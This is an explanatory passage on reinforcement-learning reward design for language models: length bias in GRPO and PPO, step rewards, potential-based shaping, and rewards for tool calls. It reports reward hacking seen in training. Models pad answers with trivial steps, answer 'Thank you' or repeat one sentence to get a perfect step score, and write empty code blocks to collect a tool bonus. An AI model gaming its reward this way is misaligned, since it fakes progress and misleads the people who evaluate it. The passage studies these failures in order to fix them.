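In April 2025, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about PPO in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*. PPO uses a second network, the value model, to predict the final reward after each token, rather than comparing a response with others in a group. The program then calculates how much each token changed the prediction. At the last token, it compares the actual reward r with the last prediction V.

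A token's advantage combines its own change with the changes at later tokens, which count for less the further away they are. A factor λ, usually 0.95, sets how quickly their weight shrinks. At 0.95, a change 100 tokens later counts for 0.6% of its full value.

If the predictions barely move until the end, the final difference r − V accounts for nearly all of the signal. Added up over every token, its contribution is

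(r − V)(1 + λ + λ² + …),

which levels off at (r − V)/(1 − λ), or 20 times the final difference, however long the response is. Averaging over L tokens gives

average loss ≈ −(r − V) / (L(1 − λ)).

A wrong answer with a final difference of −0.5 has a loss of about 0.1 at 100 tokens and 0.01 at 1,000. A right answer with a difference of +1 has a loss of about −0.2 at 100 tokens and −0.02 at 1,000. Training reduces the loss, so Fatemi and colleagues conclude that PPO favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive.

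The derivation assumes that

- the program averages the loss over the length of the response;
- λ is below 1;
- the only reward comes at the end and is not zero;
- the prediction changes by no more than a small amount ε from one token to the next;
- the final difference has the same sign as the reward.

The limit on prediction changes matters for long responses because these changes can add an error of up to ε/(1 − λ) to the average loss. This bound doesn't shrink as responses get longer, so in the worst case the error could outweigh the effect. In practice, rises and falls in the prediction should largely cancel out.

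More importantly, the argument depends on dividing the loss by length, which Liu and colleagues consider a programming error. Without that division, the loss for the wrong answer would be about 10 at either length, and writing more would no longer appear to help. Fatemi and colleagues object that removing the division makes the loss 1,000 to 30,000 times larger. Dividing by a constant instead, as Liu and colleagues do, should avoid most of that problem.

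The two explanations differ when λ equals 1. The PPO formula then gives an average loss that doesn't depend on length, apart from prediction errors, while the push on each token would still shrink as the response grows. Fatemi and colleagues warn that this setting makes training noisy and unstable, but the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* reports that PPO nearly matched GRPO on mathematics with λ at 1 and did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95.

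The inference from a lower loss to longer responses is also weaker than it looks, because an update only changes the probabilities of the tokens in a response and can't lengthen what the model has already written. A revised version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper describes a more direct mechanism for GRPO. Training on a wrong answer lowers the probability of the token that ended it, so the model is more likely to continue next time. But the proof holds every earlier token fixed. In a real update, the tokens that kept the response going also become less likely, which works against the effect.

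### Training on unsolvable and solvable problems

The experiments support the claim about PPO more strongly. Fatemi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so nearly every response earned −0.5. As the responses grew longer, the loss fell. Since the extra text never led to a right answer, it can't have been useful reasoning that training had discovered.

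In the same experiment with GRPO, responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. All the advantages were zero, so only the KL penalty affected training, and it was probably smaller for short responses. The PPO result therefore can't explain how R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with GRPO, behaved on problems it always failed.

They also tried problems that the model could sometimes solve, using three sets of four AIME questions on which its initial accuracy was 16%, 25% and 37.5%. On all three sets, with both algorithms, accuracy rose as responses got shorter.

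This suggested a second phase of training, on solvable problems only, to remove unnecessary length. Fatemi and colleagues tested it with PPO on eight mathematics problems, using two small models that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero. The table shows accuracy in percent and average length in tokens before and after this phase.

| Test | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens |
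|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 84.2 → 81.0 | 4,842 → 1,965 | 92.9 → 90.3 | 3,718 → 2,041 |
| AIME 2024 | 32.5 → 30.0 | 12,104 → 6,752 | 53.3 → 51.7 | 10,510 → 6,632 |
| AMC 2023 (competition mathematics) | 70.6 → 69.4 | 7,847 → 2,936 | 89.4 → 88.1 | 5,674 → 3,220 |
| MMLU-STEM (science and engineering) | 40.6 → 53.1 | 2,597 → 821 | 50.7 → 58.1 | 1,093 → 701 |

Average accuracy rose slightly for both models, but only because of the multiple-choice science questions. Every mathematics score fell, by between 1.2 and 3.2 points. The experimenters had picked versions of the models with short responses, and say other versions were more accurate. Still, the models used 37% to 63% fewer tokens on mathematics and lost only one to three points, which implies that most of the removed text had contributed very little to accuracy.

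### How much of the growth was useful

If the averaging rule caused most of the growth in the length of R1-Zero's answers, wrong answers should have lengthened more than right ones. Liu and colleagues measured the length of both in characters on their 500 questions.

| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Wrong answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

Right and wrong answers both became about eight times as long during training. Wrong answers were 1.7 times as long as right ones before training, and the ratio was almost the same afterwards. The questions R1-Zero still got wrong were presumably harder, which should have raised the ratio even without a bias towards long wrong answers.

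These figures make it less likely that the averaging rule is the main cause, but they don't rule it out. Each answer is graded only after it is finished, so if training on wrong answers makes the model write more, its correct answers can get longer too.

Smaller experiments have found the predicted pattern, though the size of the effect varied. In *R²PO* (2026), 100 steps of GRPO left right answers to school mathematics questions at 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones from 281 to 295, or 5%. The run was short and tested on only 100 questions. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and found that wrong answers became much longer than right ones when it averaged within each response. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer responses when it used both wrong and right answers.

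*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* considers the bias minor in GRPO, because the contributions of right and wrong answers roughly balance in each update. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that calculates one probability ratio per response. The bias may matter more for length than for accuracy. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared training on right answers alone with training on wrong answers alone, and the accuracy trends were the same under the corrected loss.

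GRPO doesn't always lengthen responses. Response length collapsed under GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*. The averaging rule can strengthen a drift towards longer responses, but the task and the starting model also influence whether responses get longer or shorter.

The token limit also affects response length. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (2026) points out that many methods for shortening responses train with a limit of about 4,000 tokens on models that previously had 16,000 to 24,000. The lower limit may shorten responses regardless of how length affects the reward. R1-Zero's responses jumped in length when DeepSeek doubled its limit during training. Neither the averaging rule nor a gradual improvement in reasoning would explain that jump on its own.

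Much of R1-Zero's early growth in response length was probably useful, since length and accuracy also rose together in runs with a corrected average. The averaging rule probably added to the growth later, when there was less accuracy left to gain. *What Broke & Why* accordingly recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep growing but accuracy doesn't. It remains uncertain how much of R1-Zero's growth was useful and how much came from the averaging rule. Liu and colleagues' direct comparisons used models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, and measuring the effect on R1-Zero, which has 671 billion, would mean repeating DeepSeek's training run with the corrected loss.

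## Rewards paid for each reasoning step

An outcome reward gives every step the same credit, so a mistake on the last line counts against all the good steps before it. Process rewards avoid this by scoring each step separately. The scorer is usually a second language model, called a process reward model, which developers train on solutions in which people have marked each step right or wrong. A cheaper way to label a step is to have a model finish the solution from that point several times and check how often it reaches the right answer.

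Standard reinforcement learning credits an action with the sum of the rewards that follow it, so the obvious way to turn step scores into a reward is to add them up. But the sum depends on the number of steps as well as their quality. Suppose a correct solution has five steps that score 0.9 each, for a total of 4.5. If the model inserts five harmless steps that also score 0.9, the total rises to 9 even though the answer is no better.

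### Adding up the scores

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, tested rewards for each reasoning step on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct. A right answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its process score, at most 1. Six padding steps scored at 0.9 would therefore earn 5.4 points, more than a right answer.

The model soon filled its responses with very short steps. Given a number sequence and asked for the tenth term, it wrote "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula", which each scored between 0.96 and 0.98. Later steps were single words, such as "ready" and "nothing", and an emoji. These scored 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the total, which reached 146.

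Gao and colleagues tried two repairs. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score r and caps the result at zero:

clipped reward = min(r − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.9, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.2 gets -0.7, so extra steps can never raise the total. Differencing replaces each step's score with that score minus the next one, and drops the last step because the answer check covers it. If the first three of four steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, and the rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, the second step's score. Each step's credit therefore no longer depends on how many steps follow it.

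The table shows accuracy in percent on the MATH test, both when the model always picks its most likely next token and when it samples.

| Reward | Most likely token | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Right answers only | 30.6 | 27.1 |
| Right answers, plus summed step scores | 11.2 | 14.7 |
| Right answers, plus clipped scores | 30.3 | 28.4 |
| Right answers, plus differenced scores | 30.7 | 28.0 |
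| Right answers, plus scores clipped and differenced | 31.4 | 28.2 |

The figures for summed scores come from the first of five passes through the data, because accuracy fell further afterwards. The repairs prevented the collapse, but the best of them scored only about a point higher than rewarding right answers alone.

### Averages and minimums

Averaging the step scores also removes the reward for extra steps. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward system for models that operate computers, uses an average so that a run earns nothing extra for being longer. When a solution contains a mistake, however, padding it with good steps can still raise its average. Using the minimum step score instead avoids this.

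| | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps at 0.9 | 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| The same, plus five harmless steps at 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |
| Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.2 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.2 |
| The same, plus five harmless steps at 0.9 | 8.3 | 0.83 | 0.2 |

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, rewarded a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, for the share of its steps that matched a reference solution. It answered 63.7% of school mathematics questions correctly, compared with 53.8% for the same model trained on final answers. But its responses differed more in length from the reference solutions, and on a sample of 45 questions only 22% of its solutions were logically well formed, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. Putting 90% of the reward's weight on steps and 10% on the answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 points compared with rewarding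 steps alone, but raised the share of well-formed solutions to 60%.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) compared the sum of step scores with their minimum on three Qwen2.5 models, using about 8,000 mathematics problems. Its version of the minimum gives the worst step's score to that step and every step before it, and nothing to later steps.

With the sum, training collapsed within 25 updates. The process reward model gave high scores to steps that discussed how to approach a problem and low scores to faulty calculations, so the model being trained learned to plan without solving anything. By update 80, its average score on five tests was about 30%, down from 39.5% before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 updates and reached the same accuracy as training on right answers in about 30% as many updates. The average scores were as follows.

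| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Right answers only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Minimum step score | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Minimum step score, plus checked answers on a tenth of the problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

The 53.3 average is less impressive than it looks because nearly all of its lead comes from one test, AMC 2023. On the other four tests, the mixed reward averaged 46.0, compared with 45.3 for rewarding only right answers. Its lead on the other two models is more convincing because it exceeds three points even without AMC.

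These scores also come from the best version saved during each run. Every run that used the minimum alone eventually failed. In one, the reward rose sharply after 270 updates while accuracy fell, because the model had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. Such answers contain no mathematical errors, and the process reward model receives only the text up to the step it is scoring, so its score can't reflect the fact that no solution follows. The checked answers on a tenth of the problems prevented this.

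Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, saw the same failure happen faster. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, and the only reward was the lowest score that a different process reward model gave to any step. Within 100 updates, the reward was perfect, accuracy was zero, and every response consisted of the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." AIME problems are very hard for a model of this size, so almost any real attempt would probably have included a bad step, and writing no mathematics was the safest choice.

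### Bonuses that cancel out

There is an older and more general solution to this problem. A simulated cyclist that earns a bonus for riding towards a goal, and loses nothing for riding away, can do best by going in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved which bonuses are safe from this. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a reasoning model, a state is the question plus the steps written so far. Then add

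γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. This bonus never changes which policies are best, a policy being a rule for choosing the next step. It is also the only kind of bonus with that guarantee. Any other kind can make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the task.

In an example response with four steps and no discount (γ = 1), the last step gives the answer, and the potential after it is zero.

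| | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential afterwards | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bonus | | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.4 | −0.8 |

The bonuses add up to

(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.4 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.4) + (0 − 0.8) = −0.2.

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the starting value remains. A response with 50 extra steps would also get −0.2, as would one that went wrong immediately. Since every response to the question gets the same total, the bonus can't change which of them earns the most.

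The potentials don't have to be accurate. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the guarantee holds for any potential in tasks of finite length, as long as the potential is zero at the end. The benefit is that each step earns its reward as soon as the model writes it, so step 3 earns 0.4 even if the answer turns out to be wrong.

Other bonuses lack this protection. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer runs or a delayed ending. Giving the bonus only once per milestone stops it from accumulating but can still change which run earns the most reward. Rewarding every rise in the potential without penalising the falls would bring back the problem of the circling cyclist, since a model could move the potential back and forth between 0.4 and 0.5 and collect 0.1 on each rise.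 *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) prevents this by rewarding a step only if it raises the model's confidence in the right answer above its previous highest level.

### Rewarding progress

The natural potential for a reasoning model is its chance of reaching the right answer from its current position. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) reward each step for the change in that chance. A step that raises it from 0.2 to 0.5 earns 0.3, and one that only restates the question earns about zero.

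At the end of a response, the chance is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In the example above, the bonuses would add up to 0.8 for a right answer and −0.2 for a wrong one. This total is the outcome reward minus a constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

Setlur and colleagues estimate the chance of success with a separate model, the prover, because using the chances of the model in training would reproduce the ordinary outcome update. The prover must also be of moderate strength, because a very strong one can succeed from almost any position and a very weak one from almost none, so a step barely changes the chance in either case. In their experiments, a 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for training both a 2-billion- and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Accuracy was over 7% higher than with an outcome reward model, and training reached the outcome model's accuracy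 about six times faster. When they instead rewarded the chance itself, as estimated with a strong prover, the models only rephrased the question, since such a prover gives a restated question a high score even though restating it makes no progress.

The theorem supports this design but does not fully guarantee it, because Setlur and colleagues' update credits each step with its own change and leaves out the later changes that would cancel it. *TACO* (2026), which uses a similar bonus, also treats the theorem as an argument for the approach rather than a guarantee, partly because the method only approximates the true chance of success.

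The approximation matters most at the end of a response. Suppose a fluent but mistaken step leaves the true chance of a correct answer at 0.2 but raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.8. The step earns a reward of 0.6. If a checker then marks the answer wrong, the estimate drops to zero and the rewards correctly add up to −0.2, although the mistaken step may still have received credit. If the same estimator also scores the finished response, the 0.6 stays in the total.

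In their second experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a process reward model that estimates the chance of success, and rewarded its estimate after the last step. Summing the changes in the estimate from step to step would give the same reward, apart from a constant for each question. During training, the estimate rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. On new problems, the average estimate was 0.246 before training and 0.641 after it, but fell to 0.472 when another model reworded the solutions without changing the mathematics. About 43% of the gain was therefore due to style. Rewarding changes in the estimate removes the reward for adding steps, but a model can still raise its reward by making its solutions sound correct.

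### When right answers are rare

The case for step rewards is strongest on hard problems. If a model has a chance p of being right and writes eight responses, the chance that all eight get the same outcome reward is

p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸.

*Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) calculates that a model with a 10% success rate has a 43% chance of failing on all eight responses to a prompt. When that happens, the outcome reward provides no guidance. Writing 16 responses would reduce the chance to 19% but take twice the compute.

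*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got no reward on 45.6% of the problems in MATH and 82.9% of those in a harder collection. One pass of ordinary training reduced these shares only to 39.9% and 78.2%. The paper's method uses step scores only when every response to a question is wrong, and otherwise uses the answer checker. It raised average accuracy on six tests by about 20% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

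This restriction greatly limits the damage a faulty process reward model can do. Some incentive to pad responses remains, because the method credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step onwards. If two wrong responses have steps that all score 0.9, the early steps of the longer one get more credit.

In formal mathematics, a program can check each step exactly. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, used the proof checker Lean to score steps and treated everything after the first error as wrong. With 64 attempts per theorem, the share of theorems one model could prove rose from 56.7% to 59.2% on one test and stayed at about 19% on a harder one. A step that Lean confirms as valid may still contribute nothing to the proof.

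*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports step-reward experiments on three sizes of model, using several ways of dividing responses into steps and scoring them, none of which worked. Designs that seemed plausible for linear algebra differed substantially from those for logic.

### The cost of scoring steps

Many favourable results compare models after the same number of updates, which leaves out the computation used to produce the scores. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted that computation in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, a study of 1,668 training runs on six small models. For their main step reward, they cut each response at five points, had the model finish it four times from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the share of right answers. This is close to the ideal version of rewarding progress because it relies on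 actual attempts instead of a learned estimate.

The extra attempts used 91% of all the tokens generated. The table compares this reward with ordinary training on right answers, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| What both methods had in equal amounts | Step reward's accuracy, relative to right answers only |
|---|---|
| Updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

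With the same number of tokens, training ran for 50 updates with the step reward and 584 with the outcome reward. Completing each response once from each cut, instead of four times, reduced the step reward's deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time. With equal training time, none of the four tested types of step reward beat ordinary training.

Accurate scores didn't guarantee better training either. In a separate set of runs, Singh and colleagues gave the step reward a large weight, and accuracy fell from 25% to 12%. Throughout the decline, the direction of the part of the update that came from scoring steps separately still almost exactly matched an independent estimate. The researchers suspect the model was over-optimizing the reward.

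The models had at most 4 billion parameters in the main comparisons, and most responses in the table's experiment had to fit within 380 tokens. With a limit of 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens shrank to 6.6 points, so step rewards may compare better on long problems, where a single score at the end provides less guidance. A trained scorer also takes less compute to use than repeated attempts, but producing its training data takes resources too. Setlur and colleagues measured their sixfold speed-up in training iterations, which doesn't include those resources.

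Singh and colleagues had more success with a method that uses less compute to avoid groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. Before each update, a small predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems, without generating extra text, and training mostly used the problems with estimates closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, Qwen3-0.6B gained 1.7 points of accuracy and Qwen2.5-1.5B gained 0.8, though doubling the initial learning rate of ordinary training came within half a point of the same result.

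## Rewards paid for tool calls

Tool calls are even easier to count than reasoning steps, because an outside program carries out each one. Developers want models to call tools when a search, a calculation or a closer look at an image would help, and some add a bonus to the reward for calls to encourage this. Others have found that their models call tools far too often, and penalize each extra call.

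### Why untrained models avoid tools

In a pilot run for *DeepEyesV2*, Hong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to train Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that takes images and text, to write and run Python code while answering questions about pictures. Early in the run, the model occasionally wrote code, but the code was often faulty or wouldn't run. As training continued, the model stopped writing code and gave only short answers.

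The outcome reward was working as intended, since the model was less accurate with tools. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on V-Star, a test of finding small details in large images, when it answered directly, but only 63.9% with tools. On MathVerse, a test of mathematics with diagrams, its score fell from 45.6% to 36.2%. If early calls make answers worse, responses without calls earn more reward, and training makes calls rarer. The model then gets too little practice to learn when a call would help. A bonus for calls can sustain that practice until the calls become useful.

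### The DeepEyes bonus

*DeepEyes* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier project by an overlapping team, had the same problem with a simpler tool. It trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to zoom in on parts of an image. The model writes the coordinates of a rectangle, and the tool returns that part of the picture. At first the model rarely zoomed in, and when it did, it often picked the wrong region.

Zheng and colleagues added a bonus to the usual rewards for accuracy and format. A response earned it only if the answer was right and the model had zoomed in at least once. They also trained one version with no bonus and another with a bonus for any zoom, even when the answer was wrong. The table gives accuracy in percent on V-Star and on two versions of HR-Bench, which uses very large images. The last row comes from a run that used the same data but had the model reason only in text.

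| Training | V-Star | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2 | 68.8 | 65.3 |
| No tool bonus | 87.4 | 53.4 | 55.4 |
| Bonus for any zoom | 87.4 | 72.1 | 71.8 |
| Bonus for a zoom with a right answer | 90.1 | 75.1 | 72.6 |
| Text reasoning only | 88.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 |

Without a bonus for zooming in, the model soon stopped doing it. With a bonus for any zoom, it kept zooming at a low, constant rate. When the bonus also required a correct answer, the model gradually zoomed in more and wrote more informative responses.

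The conditional bonus did best of the three, but it beat the bonus for any zoom by at most three points. The much larger gap between the bonus and no bonus on HR-Bench 4K is hard to interpret. Neither the text-only model nor the model trained without a bonus zoomed in, yet the text-only model scored 22 points higher, so something besides the lack of zooming must have gone wrong in the run without a bonus. The 8K images provide better evidence that zooming helps, since the model with the conditional bonus beat the text-only model by almost 12 points on them.

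The choice of training questions mattered too. Zheng and colleagues removed questions that the untrained model always or never got right. They kept questions about fine detail only if the model could solve them when it saw the correct region. The model scored 74.1% on HR-Bench 4K after training on the filtered questions, compared with 68.9% after training on unfiltered data.

### What the two bonuses pay for

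Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the bonus is also 1. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used these weights when it reproduced the DeepEyes reward for comparison. Without the format reward, the four possible responses score as follows.

| Response | No bonus | Bonus for any call | Bonus for a call with a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with a call | 1 | 2 | 2 |
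| Right, without a call | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, with a call | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong, without a call | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bonus for any call gives a wrong answer with a call the same score as a right answer without one. The conditional bonus fixes this, but a right answer with a call still scores twice as much as one without, even if the call contributed nothing.

If a model already gets a question right every time and four of its eight responses include a tool call, those four score 2 and the other four score 1. The average is 1.5, so the responses with a call have an advantage of +0.5 and the others −0.5. Training therefore makes calls more likely without improving any answer. GRPO divides by the spread of scores, which cancels out the size of the bonus, so a smaller bonus would have the same effect here.

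The bonus can also favour calls that do harm. Let p₀ be the chance of a right answer without a call, p₁ the chance with one, and b the bonus. A call raises the expected reward when

- p₁ + b > p₀, if the bonus is for any call;
- (1 + b)p₁ > p₀, if the bonus also requires a right answer.

With a conditional bonus of b = 1, calling the tool raises the expected reward unless it cuts accuracy by at least half. For a model that is right 90% of the time on its own and 50% of the time with the tool, the expected reward is 0.9 without a call and 1.0 with one. Reducing b to 0.2 would correct this by lowering the expected reward with a call to 0.6.

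Any positive bonus still rewards some useless calls. If a call doesn't change the model's chance of success, p, a conditional bonus of b still adds bp to the expected reward. This increase ranges from zero on questions the model never solves to the full bonus on questions it always solves, where it is least likely to need a tool. Removing easy questions, as Zheng and colleagues did, limits the problem at the start of training, but some of the remaining questions become easy as the model improves.

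### Empty code in DeepEyesV2

Hong and colleagues added the DeepEyes bonus to their pilot run after the model stopped writing code. At first, the model produced code that ran correctly. With further training, it settled on exactly one block of code per question, which typically contained only placeholder comments. Hong and colleagues call this reward hacking, but they don't report what share of the blocks had no code to execute.

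The reward explains why the model writes only one code block and why that block contains only a comment. The DeepEyes bonus depends on whether there is at least one call, so a second block earns nothing. Working code can fail or return a misleading result, while a comment still counts as a call and doesn't change the chance of a right answer. Hong and colleagues describe the bonus as rewarding code, without mentioning the DeepEyes condition that the answer must be right. If they kept that condition, as seems likely, it didn't prevent the hack, because the model could put an empty block in front of an answer it could already give.

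Even a stricter bonus that required the code to run without errors could be earned with a line that prints the number 1. Hong and colleagues dropped the bonus. They first trained the model on worked examples written by stronger models, keeping only those with a right final answer and error-free code. They then used reinforcement learning with rewards for accuracy and format alone. For this stage they selected questions that the original model got right at most twice in eight attempts but could solve with tools.

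After the worked examples, the model used tools on most questions. Reinforcement learning reduced that share considerably, but the number of calls still varied widely between questions, with more on harder ones. The same reward had eliminated tool use in the pilot run, when the model's code rarely worked. The outcome reward was enough to sustain tool use once calls made a right answer more likely on some questions.

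The gains were moderate. The final model scored 81.8% on V-Star, 3.3 points above the original model without tools, and 52.7% on MathVerse, 7.1 points above it. In the same comparison, the DeepEyes model scored higher on V-Star, at 85.6%, but slightly lower on both versions of HR-Bench.

*Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* also separates learning to use tools from learning to answer. Its reward includes tool use in the first stage of training and depends only on the accuracy of the answer in the second. The second stage would therefore stop rewarding any habit of making empty calls, but it wouldn't penalize the habit.

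A drop in tool calls can be a sign of success or failure. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), another project on image tools, calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12 within 300 training steps. The paper presents this as the model learning to use tools selectively. Zheng and colleagues saw a similar decline in their run without a bonus and treated it as a failure. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing whether the missing calls would have changed the answers.

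### Rewarding fewer calls

Models can also make too many calls without any bonus for them. An outcome reward scores a right answer the same after one search as after four, so it gives the model no reason to stop early. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured this in *OTC* for Search-R1, a method that trains models to use a search engine and rewards only right answers. With a limit of four searches, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 3.7 per question on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Asked whether Giuseppe Verdi and Ambroise Thomas were both opera composers, it searched for each man and then for the whole question.

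Wang and colleagues multiply the reward for a right answer by a factor that falls with the number of calls. Let m be the number of calls in a response and n the smallest number that has produced a right answer to the same question so far. In the version for GRPO, the factor simplifies to

- cos(πm / (2m + c)), when n is 0;
- sin(πm / (m + n)), when n is 1 or more.

The constant c controls how fast the reward falls, and Wang and colleagues set it to the maximum number of calls. With a limit of four calls, a right answer receives the following rewards:

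| Calls made | Fewest so far: 0 | Fewest so far: 1 | Fewest so far: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The blank cells are for cases that can't occur, because a right answer with fewer calls would become the new minimum. A wrong answer gets no reward, however few calls the model makes.

When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead of multiplying them, the model raised its reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly. The first column of the table shows why. With addition, a wrong answer with no calls would earn 1. A response with four calls and a 40% chance of being right would earn 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 on average, so guessing would earn a higher reward than searching.

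Multiplying the terms doesn't remove the trade-off entirely. If a model has a 45% chance of being right from memory and a 50% chance after one search, the expected rewards are 0.45 and 0.43, so training favours the less accurate response. The minimum can also mislead, since a single lucky guess sets n to zero and makes every later search on that question look wasteful. Wang and colleagues argue in an appendix that their reward preserves accuracy, but the argument concerns an ideal model that gets every question right.

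The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, with the average number of searches in brackets. The first two tests use the same kinds of questions as the training data, and Bamboogle is new to the model.

| Training | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (PPO) | 44.9% (3.28) | 38.0% (3.74) | 37.5% (3.64) |
| Fewer calls (PPO) | 44.6% (1.04) | 38.3% (1.46) | 39.1% (1.83) |
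| Fewer calls (GRPO) | 44.4% (0.99) | 36.6% (1.01) | 25.0% (0.78) |

On HotpotQA, the GRPO version cut searches by 73% and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. The PPO version, which doesn't track a minimum, kept more of the searches and lost almost no accuracy on any of the three tests. At least 60% of the searches on each of the first two tests therefore did very little for accuracy. On Bamboogle, the GRPO version cut too many searches and got 16 of the 64 questions right, compared with 24 for ordinary training. Some of the reduction may also be due to the prompt, which Wang and colleagues reworded to tell the model to search only when it lacked some knowledge.

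Smaller models made fewer unnecessary calls, so reducing their calls hurt accuracy. A 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 1.7 searches to begin with, and the PPO version of the reward lowered its accuracy on Natural Questions from 40.3% to 35.5%. In a preliminary test with a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model that could run code, calls on AIME 2024 fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per question and accuracy fell from 26.7% to 20.0%. That drop is only two of the exam's thirty questions, but accuracy also fell by about six points on AIME 2025.

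### Telling needed calls from needless ones

Later uses of the OTC reward have had mixed results. *ToolSciVer* (2026) trained a model to check scientific claims against charts and other evidence. Adding only the OTC factor reduced calls from 1.05 to 0.74 per claim, made responses about half as long, and raised accuracy by 4.2 points on one test and 5.1 on another. *AdaTIR* (2026), which compared methods for mathematics on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, reports that OTC consistently reduced accuracy, in one case by 14.2%. The results may differ because the share of useless calls was different before OTC was applied.

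*CARE-PO* (2026) criticizes OTC's reference point, the smallest number of calls in a successful attempt, because it comes from the model's own attempts and so moves as the model changes. The paper also cites work showing that a reward for efficiency can give every response in a group the same score, which leaves the model nothing to learn from. For example, if a right answer scores 1 and each call subtracts 0.25, a right answer after four calls and a wrong answer after none both score zero, so the reward doesn't favor the right answer.

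One way to avoid penalizing useful calls is to account for the question's difficulty. *AdaTIR* does this, and on AIME 2024 its method made 44.4% fewer calls than the baseline while answering about two more questions correctly. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) uses a penalty that depends on difficulty and also encourages the model to attempt questions without tools. This mainly removed calls on easy questions, without reducing accuracy. The savings were smaller for 3-billion-parameter models than for 7-billion-parameter ones because the smaller models made fewer redundant calls, which is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings.

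Average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a method removes the right calls. *R²* (2026) sorted the questions in seven image benchmarks by whether a tool made a difference. Between 20% and 68% of the questions in each benchmark didn't need one, and most models already got them right. Questions on which a tool helped or hurt made up at most 15%. A method could therefore make a model much worse at using tools where they matter and barely change its average accuracy. Training with the paper's own reward cut calls per question from 1.17 to 0.99 and raised accuracy from 63.3% to 68.1%. Ordinary training on right answers reached 68.0%, so the reward's efficiency terms added almost nothing to accuracy, but they cut calls by 12% compared with ordinary training.

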